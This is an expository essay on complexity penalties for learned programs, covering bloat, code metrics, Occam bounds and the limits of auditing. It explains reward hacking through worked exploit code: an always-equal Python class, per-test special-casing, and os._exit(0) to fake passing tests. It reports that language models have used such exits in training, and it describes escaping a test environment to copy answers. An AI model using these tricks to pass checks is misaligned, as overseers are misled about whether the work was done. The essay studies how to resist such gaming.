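# Complexity penalties for keeping learned programs auditable and resistant to gaming

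## Complexity penalties on learned programs and what they are for

A complexity penalty is an amount subtracted from a candidate program's score during a search if the program is long or intricate. Researchers apply it to learned programs, which are code, or rules that could be written as code, produced by a search or training process rather than by a person. Genetic programming, an old family of such searches, randomly alters programs and selects the ones that score well. In newer searches, a language model writes the candidates.

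Without a penalty, learned programs tend to grow with no significant gain in score, which Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) call bloat in *GP Theory and its Applications*. One explanation they review is that above a certain size the spread of scores hardly changes and long programs far outnumber short ones, so a search finds more long programs than short ones with any given score. They add that large programs take more computation to evolve and run, are hard to interpret, and may do badly on cases outside the tests. People also penalize size in the hope that short programs have less room for tricks that earn the score without doing the job.

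### How a search finds the wrong program

The simplest search of this kind is the (1+1) GP, described by Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*. It keeps a single program as a syntax tree, with functions such as + at the internal nodes and variables and constants at the leaves. In each round, the algorithm copies the tree, makes one or more random edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a node), and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

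Suppose the job is to find the longest unbroken run of positive numbers in a list: a shop's longest streak of profitable days, say. The evaluator, which is whatever produces the number that the search tries to raise, holds twenty lists with their right answers and gives a point for each match. A good search might arrive at this:

```python
def longest_run(xs):
    best = run = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
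            run = run + 1
        else:
            run = 0
        if run > best:
            best = run
    return best
```

It scores 20. So does a chain of lines like `if xs == [2, -1, 4, 5]: return 2`, one for each test, which is right on those twenty lists and on no others. And so does a program that never looks at the list at all:

```python
class Yes:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
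def longest_run(xs):
    return Yes()
```

Python lets a class define what "equal" means for its own objects, and the `Yes` class defines its objects as equal to everything. The evaluator compares a `Yes` object with the right answer, finds a match, and awards the point.

Both programs are reward hacks, meaning they get a high score from the evaluator without doing the intended task, but complexity penalties affect them very differently. The chain of `if` lines is special-casing, which hard-codes answers to particular tests, so the code grows with the number of tests. `Yes` is a general exploit, a single piece of code that gets the score on every test, however many there are.

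Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea a formal test. A proxy (here the number of tests passed) and a true goal (here being right on any list) are hackable if there are two policies, or here programs, where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the goal. For example, the chain of `if` lines passes twenty tests but is useless, while an unfinished program that goes wrong only when the longest run ends the list might pass sixteen and is right on most lists it will ever be given.

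This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard. Skalse and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the proxy and the goal improve together for a while, then the goal collapses as the proxy keeps rising. Early in the shop search, programs that pass more tests are also better at finding streaks. Once the search finds `Yes`, the score carries no information about streaks. This can happen even when the optimiser isn't intelligent. One of their examples is an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator.

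### What a penalty can count

Character count is the crudest choice. The ten-line function has 196 characters, including indentation and line breaks. It has 41 tokens, if a token is a Python name, number, sign or keyword (a language model's tokens are fragments of text, and the count depends on the model). Renaming `longest_run`, `best` and `run` to single letters removes 34 characters and leaves the token count unchanged, but it also removes the only words that explained the code. A penalty on characters therefore encourages less readable code.

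Genetic programming more often counts the nodes of the syntax tree, and renaming variables doesn't change that count. The line `run = run + 1` has five nodes: the assignment, its target `run`, the plus sign, and the plus sign's two operands, `run` and `1`.

Counting branches takes a little more work. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, draws a program as a graph, with a node for each stretch of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible step from one stretch to another. Cyclomatic complexity is then

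v = e − n + 2p

for e edges, n nodes and p separate pieces (one, for a single function). The ten-line function has ten edges and eight nodes, so v = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. There is a short cut, which McCabe proves: count the decisions and add one. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of a tool that measures Python code, adds one for each `if`, `for`, `while`, `and` or `or` and nothing for `else`. One `for` and two `if`s make three, plus one is four again.

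Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through the code, meaning the size of a basic set from which every other path can be built by combination. McCabe chose it over the total number of paths because a loop can make that total infinite. He also shows that adding or removing statements without decisions doesn't change the complexity, so a thousand such lines in a row have a complexity of 1. A penalty on branches alone is therefore easy to evade. The special-casing program has a complexity of 21 when written as twenty `if`s, but the same cheat has a complexity of 1 when written as a dictionary that maps each list to its answer.

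Halstead's measures, from 1977, start from operators and operands. Conventions differ on what counts as which. Take the signs `=`, `>` and `+` and the keywords as operators (with `for … in` as one), names and numbers as operands, and ignore brackets and colons. The function then has 14 operators, 8 of them distinct, and 19 operands, 7 of them distinct. With Radon's formulas the rest is arithmetic:

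- length N = 14 + 19 = 33, and vocabulary η = 8 + 7 = 15
- volume V = N log₂ η = 33 × 3.907 ≈ 129
- difficulty D = (8 / 2) × (19 / 7) ≈ 10.9
- effort E = D × V ≈ 1,400

Halstead estimated programming time in seconds by dividing effort by 18, which gives about 78 seconds here. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether such a number predicts how well people understand the code. Tools also report a maintainability index, which combines volume, cyclomatic complexity and line count, but Radon's documentation warns that this index is still very experimental.

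Description length is the number of bits needed to write a program down in a fixed language or code. At eight bits a character, the ten-line function takes 196 × 8 = 1,568 bits. Halstead's volume is also a rough description length. It gives the function's 33 symbols 3.9 bits each, or about 129 bits in total, for a recipient who already has the table of fifteen symbols and can guess the layout. The function's description length therefore depends on what the recipient is supposed to know beforehand.

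Unlike the other measures, running time depends on the input. The function makes three or four tests and assignments for each number in the list, so a list ten times as long takes about ten times the work, while every other count stays the same. A short program can run for a very long time, which is a reason to penalize both length and running time. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, does this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length in bits.

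The idea of penalizing length is older than genetic programming. Ray Solomonoff in 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin soon after independently developed what is now called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Changing the programming language shifts it by at most a constant, but no program can compute it in general, so any practical use needs a substitute. Jorma Rissanen proposed one in 1978, minimum description length, which selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and to describe the data with its help. Genetic programming researchers adopted length penalties in the early 1990s under the name of parsimony pressure, which *GP Theory and its Applications* traces to Koza in 1992 and to Zhang and Mühlenbein in 1993. Iba and colleagues soon made the link to minimum description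 length explicit with a score that adds the bits needed to encode a program's tree to the bits needed to encode its errors.

### Five ways to apply it

The best-known form is a weighted sum, score − λ × size, where the penalty weight λ is the number of points subtracted per unit of size. Let λ be 0.01 points per character, so that a hundred characters lower the result as much as one failed test. The table adds a fourth program, which returns 0 for every list and is assumed to pass one of the twenty tests. Every test list is assumed to be about as long as the one above.

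| Program | Tests passed | Characters | Score − 0.01 × characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line function | 20 | 196 | 18.04 |
| Special-casing, one `if` per test | 20 | 760 | 12.40 |
| General exploit (`Yes`) | 20 | 97 | 19.03 |
| `return 0` | 1 | 33 | 0.67 |

The penalty moves the special-casing program far down the ranking. It also ranks the general exploit first, above the honest function, although the two tied without a penalty. And it only ranks special-casing below the honest function if there are enough tests. With four tests, the special-casing program would have 168 characters and beat the honest one, but with five it would have 205 and lose. Generalisation bounds formalise this kind of comparison.

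The hard part is choosing λ. If it is too low, *GP Theory and its Applications* reports that runs "will still bloat wildly". If it is too high, runs converge on tiny, useless programs. In the table, `return 0` overtakes the ten-line function once λ passes about 0.117. Good values depend on the problem, the building blocks and the search settings, so a value that worked on one task is a poor guide to the next. Poli and McPhee instead recompute λ in every generation as the covariance of size and score divided by the variance of size. This is the slope of the line that best predicts score from size in the current population, so the penalty cancels any advantage size confers, and average size stays roughly at its starting value.

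A tie-break avoids the exchange rate. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) describes a rule that prefers the smaller tree only when two programs have equal scores or equal ranks, so the search never gives up a test to make a program shorter. In two experiments, the rule produced smaller trees and kept good scores, particularly when combined with a limit on tree depth. It has little effect where scores are fine-grained and rarely tie, which is presumably why the paper allows for equal ranks. In the shop example, three programs tie at 20, and the tie-break picks `Yes`.

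A hard cap forbids any program above a certain size. Many systems respond to an oversized offspring by putting its parent back into the population. Parents close to the limit are the most likely to produce oversized offspring, so the search keeps copying them, and the population fills up with programs just under the cap. It is better to give the oversized offspring a score of zero or to try the edit again. *GP Theory and its Applications* notes that caps on depth favour bushy trees and caps on size favour stringy ones. The chapter's rule of thumb for setting the cap is to estimate the size of the smallest program that could solve the problem and add 50 to 200 per cent. The Tarpeian method is a gentler alternative that gives a score of zero to a random share of the longer-than-average programs without running them, which also saves computation.

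McCabe's projects capped the cyclomatic complexity of human-written modules at 10, and programmers who exceeded the cap had to split the module or redo it. He allowed one exception, for modules where a single selection is followed by a large number of independent cases. This is reasonable for people writing honest code, but a special-casing program has the same structure, so a search under the same rules could exploit the exception.

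Keeping a Pareto front avoids having to set the weight of the complexity penalty in advance. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe the method as treating score and size as equal objectives. The search keeps every program unless another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A person then chooses from the front, deciding how much extra length a point of score justifies. This helps only if the right program is on the front. Among the four programs in the table, `Yes` has the same score as the honest ten-line function and is shorter, so the front contains only `Yes` and `return 0`, and the person choosing never sees the honest function.

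The last option leaves the search alone and simplifies the winning program afterwards, cutting or rewriting pieces as long as the score holds. The search loses no capability, but it still needs all the computation that large programs require. Because the score depends only on the tests, the simplifier can remove untested safeguards along with dead code. For example, without `else: run = 0`, the ten-line function counts all the profitable days instead of the longest streak, but the tests won't catch this if the positive numbers in every test list form one block.

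### Readable, cheap to check, hard to game

People claim that short learned programs are human-readable, take little time and skill to audit for correctness, and do not exploit flaws in the evaluator. A program can easily have some of these properties without the others.

McCabe gives an example of code that is easy to read but hard to check. Some firms at the time limited the length of modules, and IBM's limit was 50 lines. His example is a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `IF THEN` constructs. Each construct is easy to follow, but the program could have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths (2^25), of which testers would probably only ever try a small fraction. A sorting network can be hard to understand but easy to check. It is a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare these two positions and swap them if they are out of order". *GP Theory and its Applications* mentions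 a network for seven items that genetic programming produced with only 16 steps. Reading the steps gives hardly any idea of why they work, but checking them is trivial, because a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, and there are just 128 such sequences of seven items.

`Yes` is readable and easy to check, but it is a hack. A reviewer who knows Python would see the problem within seconds, which is easier than finding the same trick in a thousand lines. The program's brevity only helps if someone reads it.

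An evaluation can also resist gaming without requiring programs to be short or clear. Suppose the evaluator draws fresh random lists each time, computes the correct answers with a trusted program, runs the candidate in isolation, and accepts only plain integers from it. Both hacks then fail, even though the evaluator never measures program length. A ten-thousand-line program could pass without gaming the test and still be unreadable.

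A cap on length does not guarantee a safe evaluator, even in principle. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a goal can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but that for any finite set of policies, such as the programs a cap allows, some non-trivial unhackable pair exists. There is no reason to expect the twenty tests and the shopkeeper's actual goal to be such a pair, and any cap that allows the honest function also allows `Yes`.

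People can game a program, just as a program can game its evaluator. Suppose the shop chain adopts the ten-line function, publishes it, and pays managers a bonus for their longest profitable streak. A manager who reads it sees that a single bad day sets `run` back to zero, and shifts a sale from a good day to the bad one. Nothing is wrong with the code or the tests that selected it, but the inputs have changed because the manager knew the rule. Skalse and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Brevity may well reduce one kind of gaming and increase the other, because it leaves a search less room for special-casing but makes a published rule easier for the people under it to learn and work around. Keeping the rule secret would make the manager's trick harder, but it would also shut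 out the outside auditors for whom someone kept it short.

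## Theory: what a length penalty rules out

In the shop example, the special-casing program beat the honest function with four tests and lost to it with five. Statistical learning theory turns that kind of comparison into a guarantee called the Occam bound, after the maxim of preferring simple explanations. It limits how much worse a program can do on new cases than on its tests, based on the program's length in bits and the number of tests.

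### The Occam bound

Suppose someone picks a single program, then draws n tests independently from the source that will supply new cases. The program's true error is the probability that it fails a new case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on the tests is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 tests and ε = 0.02, that is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

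A search doesn't pick its program beforehand. It tries many and keeps the best scorer, and among 3,000 candidates it would be no surprise if one looked two points better than it is. The remedy is to demand more evidence for longer programs, because there are more of them. Write every program in a prefix code, a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a program ends. If b is the length of a program's codeword in bits, the numbers 2^(−b) add up to at most 1 over all programs. (A run of coin tosses spells out a given codeword with probability 2^(−b), and no run can begin with two different codewords.)

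Now choose a total risk δ, such as 0.05, and give each program the share δ × 2^(−b). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives each program its own margin. By the union bound, the probability that at least one program exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, and that sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program satisfies

true error ≤ error on the tests + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

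This bound holds for all programs at once, so it holds for the one the search returns, however many candidates the search tried. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives it from a sharper bound that uses exact binomial probabilities. If a program passes every test, a simpler and smaller margin applies: (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. The table gives both margins for 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05. The middle row is for the ten-line shop function, encoded at eight bits a character plus eight bits to mark its end.

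| Length in bits | General margin | Margin if the program passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 1,576 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With twenty tests, the general margin for the ten-line function is above 5, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The function is right, but its length and the twenty tests it passed aren't enough to prove that.

The special-casing program gets no guarantee, however many tests there are. Each test adds a line of about 37 characters, or 296 bits, so b grows in proportion to n and the margin stays at about 10. The margin falls below 1 only for programs shorter than about 2.9 bits per test, and below 0.1 only for those shorter than about one bit per 35 tests. A length penalty works against special-casing in this sense. Passing the tests is poor evidence that a long program is right, though it may still be right.

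Langford also proves that on some problems nobody can make the exact bound much tighter without further information. In one of his examples, choosing a rule using the same data that tests it widens the error interval only modestly. The rule always predicts "no rain" and errs on 38 of 100 days. If those days played no part in choosing the rule, its true error lies between 0.30 and 0.47 at his confidence level. If the forecaster used those days to choose the rule, but had set aside a tenth of the total risk for it beforehand (about 3.3 bits), the interval widens to between 0.26 and 0.51.

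The guarantee has three conditions. First, the tests must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the program will meet in use, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his model. If the test lists come from busy city shops and the chain then runs the program on seaside shops that lose money all winter, the bound does not apply. Second, someone must fix the code before seeing the tests. Halstead's volume fails this condition because its table of symbols comes from the finished program. Third, the score must be right on each case. If the answer key contains a systematic mistake, the bound guarantees only that programs reproducing the mistake will keep scoring well, and the same is true of a general exploit such as `Yes`.

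### The price of a branch

The bound judges whole programs, but a search adds and deletes pieces. Let the score be the share of tests passed minus λ times the number of tokens. A branch of c tokens that wins k of the n tests adds k/n to the score and costs λc, so it pays only if

k/n > λc

With 100 tests and λ = 0.001, a branch of 15 tokens, about the size of `if xs == [2, -1, 4, 5]: return 2`, adds a penalty of 0.015. If the branch makes only one more test pass, it adds 0.010 to the score, so the search drops it. The search drops similar branches for the other 99 tests for the same reason.

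The same calculation applies to legitimate code. Suppose the shop's records mark closed days in a special way, and handling them properly takes 60 tokens. That branch adds 0.060 to the penalty, so the search keeps it only if it corrects the result on more than 6 of the 100 tests. If closed days matter in one list out of twenty, the branch corrects only about 5 tests, so the search deletes it and the final program gets those lists wrong.

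More tests make this loss smaller. With n tests, a branch of c tokens that wins only one test stops being worth adding once λ reaches 1/(nc). If c is 15, a 60-token branch at that λ has to win more than 60/15 = 4 tests, whatever the total. Four tests are 4 per cent of cases in a set of 100 and 0.04 per cent in a set of 10,000. A designer with a large test set can therefore use a small λ and keep much rarer cases, so much of the capability lost to a penalty is lost because there are few tests.

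A cheating program can use fewer than 15 tokens per test, because it only has to tell the lists apart, not store them. If the test lists all have different sums, it can use a dictionary from sums to answers, where an entry such as `10: 2,` has four tokens. Each entry adds 0.004 to the penalty and 0.010 to the score. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, λ has to exceed 0.0025, and then the 60-token branch for closed days must get more than 15 additional tests right to raise the net score. A cheating program can also pack all the answers into the digits of one very large number, which counts as a single token. A penalty on characters or bits removes this loophole because it grows with the length of the number.

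The small penalty on each dictionary entry matters more before the search has found the honest function, which has 41 tokens and scores 0.959 at λ = 0.001, compared with less than 0.6 for a full dictionary. It also matters more when an almost correct program fails three tests and adding three dictionary entries takes fewer tokens than repairing it.

Minimum description length gives one bit of program the same weight as one bit of errors. In the worst case, this weighting penalizes length too weakly. Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2004 that a learner using it can remain worse than the best available rule however much data it gets. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) builds on that result and works out what happens at every other weighting.

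### The same rule for decision trees

For decision trees the price of a branch is a theorem. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a case until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction, so it amounts to a set of nested `if` statements. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present an algorithm that finds the tree with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

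and proves that no other tree does better. Take such a tree and merge two leaves that hang from the same question. Removing the question loses some accuracy, a, and saves λ, because the tree has one leaf fewer. If a were less than λ the smaller tree would have the lower total, which contradicts the claim that the original was best. So every final question in an optimal tree must raise accuracy by at least λ.

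An optimal tree also has at most 1/(2λ) leaves, each of which must correctly classify at least a share λ of all the data. Removing a final question merges its two leaves into one that predicts the more common answer among its cases, so the merged leaf errs on at most half of them. A final question can therefore raise accuracy by λ only if it covers at least 2λ of the data. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used records of 7,215 people to predict who would be arrested within two years, with λ = 0.005. A final question had to get at least 37 more people right and cover at least 73, and the tree could have no more than 100 leaves. The penalty ruled out a leaf added to fit just one person, but it would also rule out a real pattern that improved predictions for only thirty people.

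The theorem covers only the last question on each path. An earlier question may gain nothing by itself if the questions below it gain enough to compensate, just as a line of code that sets a variable passes no additional tests until another line uses the variable. Merging a subtree of j leaves into one leaf reduces the penalty by (j − 1)λ, so the subtree as a whole must gain at least that much.

The proof compares the best tree only with the tree that has the merged leaves, so it doesn't require the best tree to beat every other tree. Any program whose penalized score can't be improved by a single deletion has the same property. Genetic programming can't prove that its result is the best possible, but simplifying the result afterwards can give it this property if the simplifier uses the penalized score.

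*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any measure of loss that rises with false positives and false negatives, including one based on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and on negative cases. This suggests a way to protect rare cases. Suppose 100 cases out of 10,000 are positive and λ is 0.001. Under plain accuracy, a final question must fix at least ten cases. Under balanced accuracy, a question that fixes one positive case and breaks nothing else improves the score by 1/200, or 0.005, which equals the penalty for five leaves. But a leaf that memorizes that one case improves the score just as much, so the weighting that protects rare cases also rewards memorizing them.

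### When the search reuses its tests

A search scores thousands of programs on the same tests, and each new candidate builds on earlier ones that scored well. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, study the same problem in machine-learning research, where many thousands of papers have used one collection of labelled images, ImageNet. If a researcher designs t models in advance and then tests them all on N cases, the best score overstates true performance by an amount on the order of √(log t / N). If each design can depend on earlier scores, the gap can reach the order of √(t/N). The score may then be uninformative once t passes N, which happens after 10,000 evaluations in an evolutionary search with 10,000 tests.

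If a model takes k bits to describe, the same union bound as before shows that the gap is at most a small constant times √(k/N), a limit that doesn't involve t.

A neural network can have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so Arora and Zhang measure the length of the instructions for reproducing it. Anyone with those instructions and the public training data can train another network that performs about as well. The instructions are written for an imaginary referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created but, like Rip van Winkle, has slept ever since. They can simply say "Train with momentum 0.9", because that technique is older than the test set. They can't just say "Use Batch Normalization", because that technique came later and researchers may have adopted it precisely because it did well on tests like these. The instructions have to spell out its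 formula, which takes about 100 bits.

By this count ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, has a description of 426 bits. None of its five guesses is correct for 4.49 per cent of 50,000 test images, and the bound limits its error on new images to 7.39 per cent. The Hoeffding version above would give about 10 per cent; this bound is tighter because low error rates vary less from sample to sample. The count involves judgement, since it treats the design of an earlier network, AlexNet, as given because its makers probably developed it without the 2012 test data. Without that allowance the description grows to 729 bits and the bound to 8.49 per cent. Counting 10 bits per English word instead of one bit per character raises the bound only from 7.39 to 7.89 per cent, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice.

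Many searches for learned programs save useful helper functions and let later programs call them. A one-line program that calls `helper_7` is short only if `helper_7` existed before the tests did. Otherwise the helper may contain answers to the tests, so the length penalty has to count the helper's code too.

### A language model as the code

Encoding a program at eight bits per character is wasteful, because most strings of characters aren't programs. A probability distribution over programs can give a shorter code, since a program with probability P needs only about log₂(1/P) bits. A language model defines such a distribution. It assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text, so predictable text gets a short description.

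*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tries this on prompts. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. A classifier consists of one written description for each class, and CLIP assigns a picture to the class whose description fits best. The paper's search tries every possible next word and keeps the one that most improves accuracy on the training pictures. CLIP has about 50,000 tokens, so a code that treats them all alike uses 15.6 bits for each, while a code based on a language model uses far fewer for likely words.

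The resulting bound on ImageNet error is 32 per cent, within 6 points of the actual test error. Two earlier bounds for ordinary networks, which also didn't use the data to choose the code, were 93 and 96.5 per cent, although Akinwande and colleagues warn that the methods and architectures differ. A second version of the search also gives each new token a bonus, weighted by β, for being probable under a language model. This bonus acts as a complexity penalty. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) pursues similar bounds for smaller samples, using more informative priors.

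These papers study prompts, and code may behave differently. The measure is still appealing for code because a descriptive name such as `longest_run` would probably be easy for a language model to predict, so shortening it to one letter would barely reduce the penalty. A table of arbitrary answers would still be heavily penalized, because the model couldn't predict them.

If the model's training text included a benchmark's answers, however, the model may predict them easily, and the special-casing program then gets a short description. Such a model fails Arora and Zhang's requirement that the referee know nothing about the test data. Likewise, the bound for CLIP no longer applies if CLIP's training data included the pictures used to choose the prompts.

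### Does simplicity make a program more accurate?

Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people confuse two versions of Occam's razor. The first is that if two models are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler is better because simplicity is valuable in itself. The second, which Domingos rejected, is that if two models do equally well on the training data, the simpler will probably be more accurate on new cases.

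Webb's *Occam's razor in machine learning* offers software that systematically adds complexity to the trees grown by C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, and thereby reduces their prediction error. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which limits how badly a short program can predict but doesn't rule out a longer one predicting better.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, goes further and argues that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. The paper numbers all possible rules and allows only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n, the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long, but there are only about n / ln n of them. If one classifies all n examples correctly, the union bound limits the chance that its true error is q or more to about n(1 − q)^n / ln n. For 1,000 examples and q = 0.02, that is less than one in a million.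 The guarantee comes from having few candidates. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a plain-language guide from 2019, defines a "simple" class of models as one with few members.

If the number of candidates matters, so does the way the search reached its answer. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos calculates a hypothesis's expected error from the search steps that led to it, so the same hypothesis can have different expected errors in different searches. Two versions of the method significantly improved a rule learner's accuracy. Langford reports a related approach that describes a classifier by the sequence of choices its learning algorithm made and still uses the Occam bound. On the data sets he plots, this always gave a bound below 1, and on some of the smaller ones it beat the usual practice of holding back a fifth of the data for testing.

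The objection holds against the claim that short programs are accurate because they are short, but the case against special-casing needs only a counting argument. A hundred yes-or-no tests have 2^100 possible answer keys. Any prefix code has at most 2^80 programs of 80 bits or fewer, and each produces one set of answers, so together they can match at most one key in a million. This is true of every code, including Shalizi's odd ones. A code can make any particular program short, but it can't provide short programs for more than a tiny fraction of the possible keys. When a short program passes many tests, it has either found a pattern in the answers or bypassed the comparison with the key.

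Philosophers still disagree about how much this justifies Occam's razor. Daniel Herrmann described "anti-Occam" algorithms in 2020, and Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis published a reply in 2025. Shalizi thinks Herrmann's algorithms are well defined but depend on how one represents the rules, and he points out that the original Occam algorithms do too. Because of that dependence, a length penalty can resist special-casing in learned programs without making them readable. A code that gave its shortest codewords to Shalizi's monstrous rules would still satisfy the bound while favouring programs nobody could read.

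## Theory: what a short program can still hide

The counting argument against special-casing doesn't rule out a general exploit. Suppose the evaluator loads the candidate program, runs the tests, and then reads the exit code, the number that a process returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means that no test failed. The following program gets full marks:

```python
import os
os._exit(0)
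```

This program ends the process with code zero before any test can fail. Researchers have caught language models using exits like this in training. By the earlier count the program has 8 tokens, so with λ = 0.001 it scores 1 − 0.008 = 0.992, while a correct program of 200 tokens scores 1 − 0.200 = 0.800.

As with `Yes`, the penalty turns a tie into a preference for the exploit. No choice of λ reverses this preference, because the gap is 192λ, which grows as λ rises. More tests don't help either. The gap also grows with the difficulty of the job, because the honest program gets longer while the exploit's length depends only on the flaw in the evaluator. An honest program of 41 tokens scores 0.033 less than the exploit. An honest program of 2,000 tokens scores −1, below the zero that an empty file gets for failing every test.

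The Occam bound also applies to the exploit's score. If this 176-bit program passes 10,000 tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that the evaluator will fail it on at most 1.3 per cent of new ones.

A length penalty does help when the shortest exploit is longer than the honest program, so a designer who uses one doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Suppose the evaluator also requires a secret random number that its own code prints after the last test. The exit program now fails, and a cheating program has to find the number in memory, which might take 300 tokens. The honest program then scores 0.800 and the cheating program 0.700.

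### High-complexity and low-complexity hacks

Some researchers make a similar distinction for reward hacking in general. A high-complexity hack is a peculiar set of actions that happens to earn a high reward in one setting, such as an odd sequence of moves in an Atari game. This resembles overfitting, and the language models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) did something similar when they listed labels for individual cases instead of learning the rule behind them. A low-complexity hack is a general policy that maximizes a reward the designer specified badly.

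On this view, the behaviour the designer wants is often only metastable: a weak search may settle on it, but a stronger search is more likely to find a different behaviour that scores better. A length penalty makes complex programs score worse and can make simple ones score better. It may therefore change which hacks a search finds without making hacks rarer.

A long program can still count as "low-complexity" if the penalty measures only the length of its final answer. For example, a program could pass every test by breaking out of its test environment, finding the server with the answer key and copying the answers. That might take thousands of lines, which a penalty on the program's own length would count against it.

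### Why short doesn't mean checkable

People also hope that a short program will be easy to check, whether or not it is honest. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the longest streak for every list". It shows that no checking program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

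The shop function shows why. We can put any program P that needs no input in front of the ten-line function, so that the combined program first runs P and then finds the streak. The combined program is right on every list if P eventually stops, and never gives an answer if P runs forever. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

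A cap on length leaves only finitely many programs, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists, but someone still has to work out the entries. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, gives an idea of how hard this is. It concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, following rules that depend on the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it. Radó asked for the most steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops.

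For five states the answer is 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs this long in 1989, but it took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify one, which is less than six characters of text. Once redundant cases were removed, the proof had to settle 181,385,789 of them. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before entering an endless loop. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

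A sixth state raises the description to about 56 bits, or seven characters, and allows machines that nobody has been able to prove either stop or run forever. One of these, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies an even number by 3/2 or replaces an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic argument suggests this is extremely unlikely, but Blanchard and colleagues expect a proof to be very hard because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which is unsolved. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 undecided six-state machines, up to equivalence, on 30 October 2026.

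Small programs can also encode famous problems. One 25-state machine stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. By the same count, the machine is about 333 bits long, roughly a fifth the length of the ten-line shop function.

People found these machines by looking for extreme cases, and a search for shop programs is unlikely to return one. An auditor can also reject any program that nobody can verify, so the undecidable cases need not cause harm, though rejecting them sacrifices some capability. Alternatively, the designer can restrict the language to decision trees, for example, which always stop after a fixed number of tests, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. A limit on running time settles whether a program stops on a particular list, but not whether it is right on every list.

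The busy beaver project also produced long code that is easy to check. The main proof has 27,274 lines, but Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs, can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev had tackled the same problem with a much shorter program, about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. It came without a proof, and Blanchard and colleagues describe its results as difficult to validate.

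### The shortest programs look patternless

Making a program as short as possible also makes it harder to read. Let p be the shortest program that produces some output. Suppose p were repetitive enough that another program q, 100 bits shorter, could print it. Then a program that runs q and then runs whatever q prints would produce the same output. If the extra instructions add 40 bits to q, this program is 60 bits shorter than p, which contradicts the assumption that p is the shortest. So a shortest program can contain almost no patterns that could be used to compress it.

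Readers depend on such patterns. Descriptive names, familiar layouts and repeated structures let a reader guess the next line from the last one, but they take up bits that a perfect compressor would save. A moderate penalty leaves a program far from this limit and may at first remove mostly dead code. The theory doesn't establish at what point further shortening starts to make the program harder to read.

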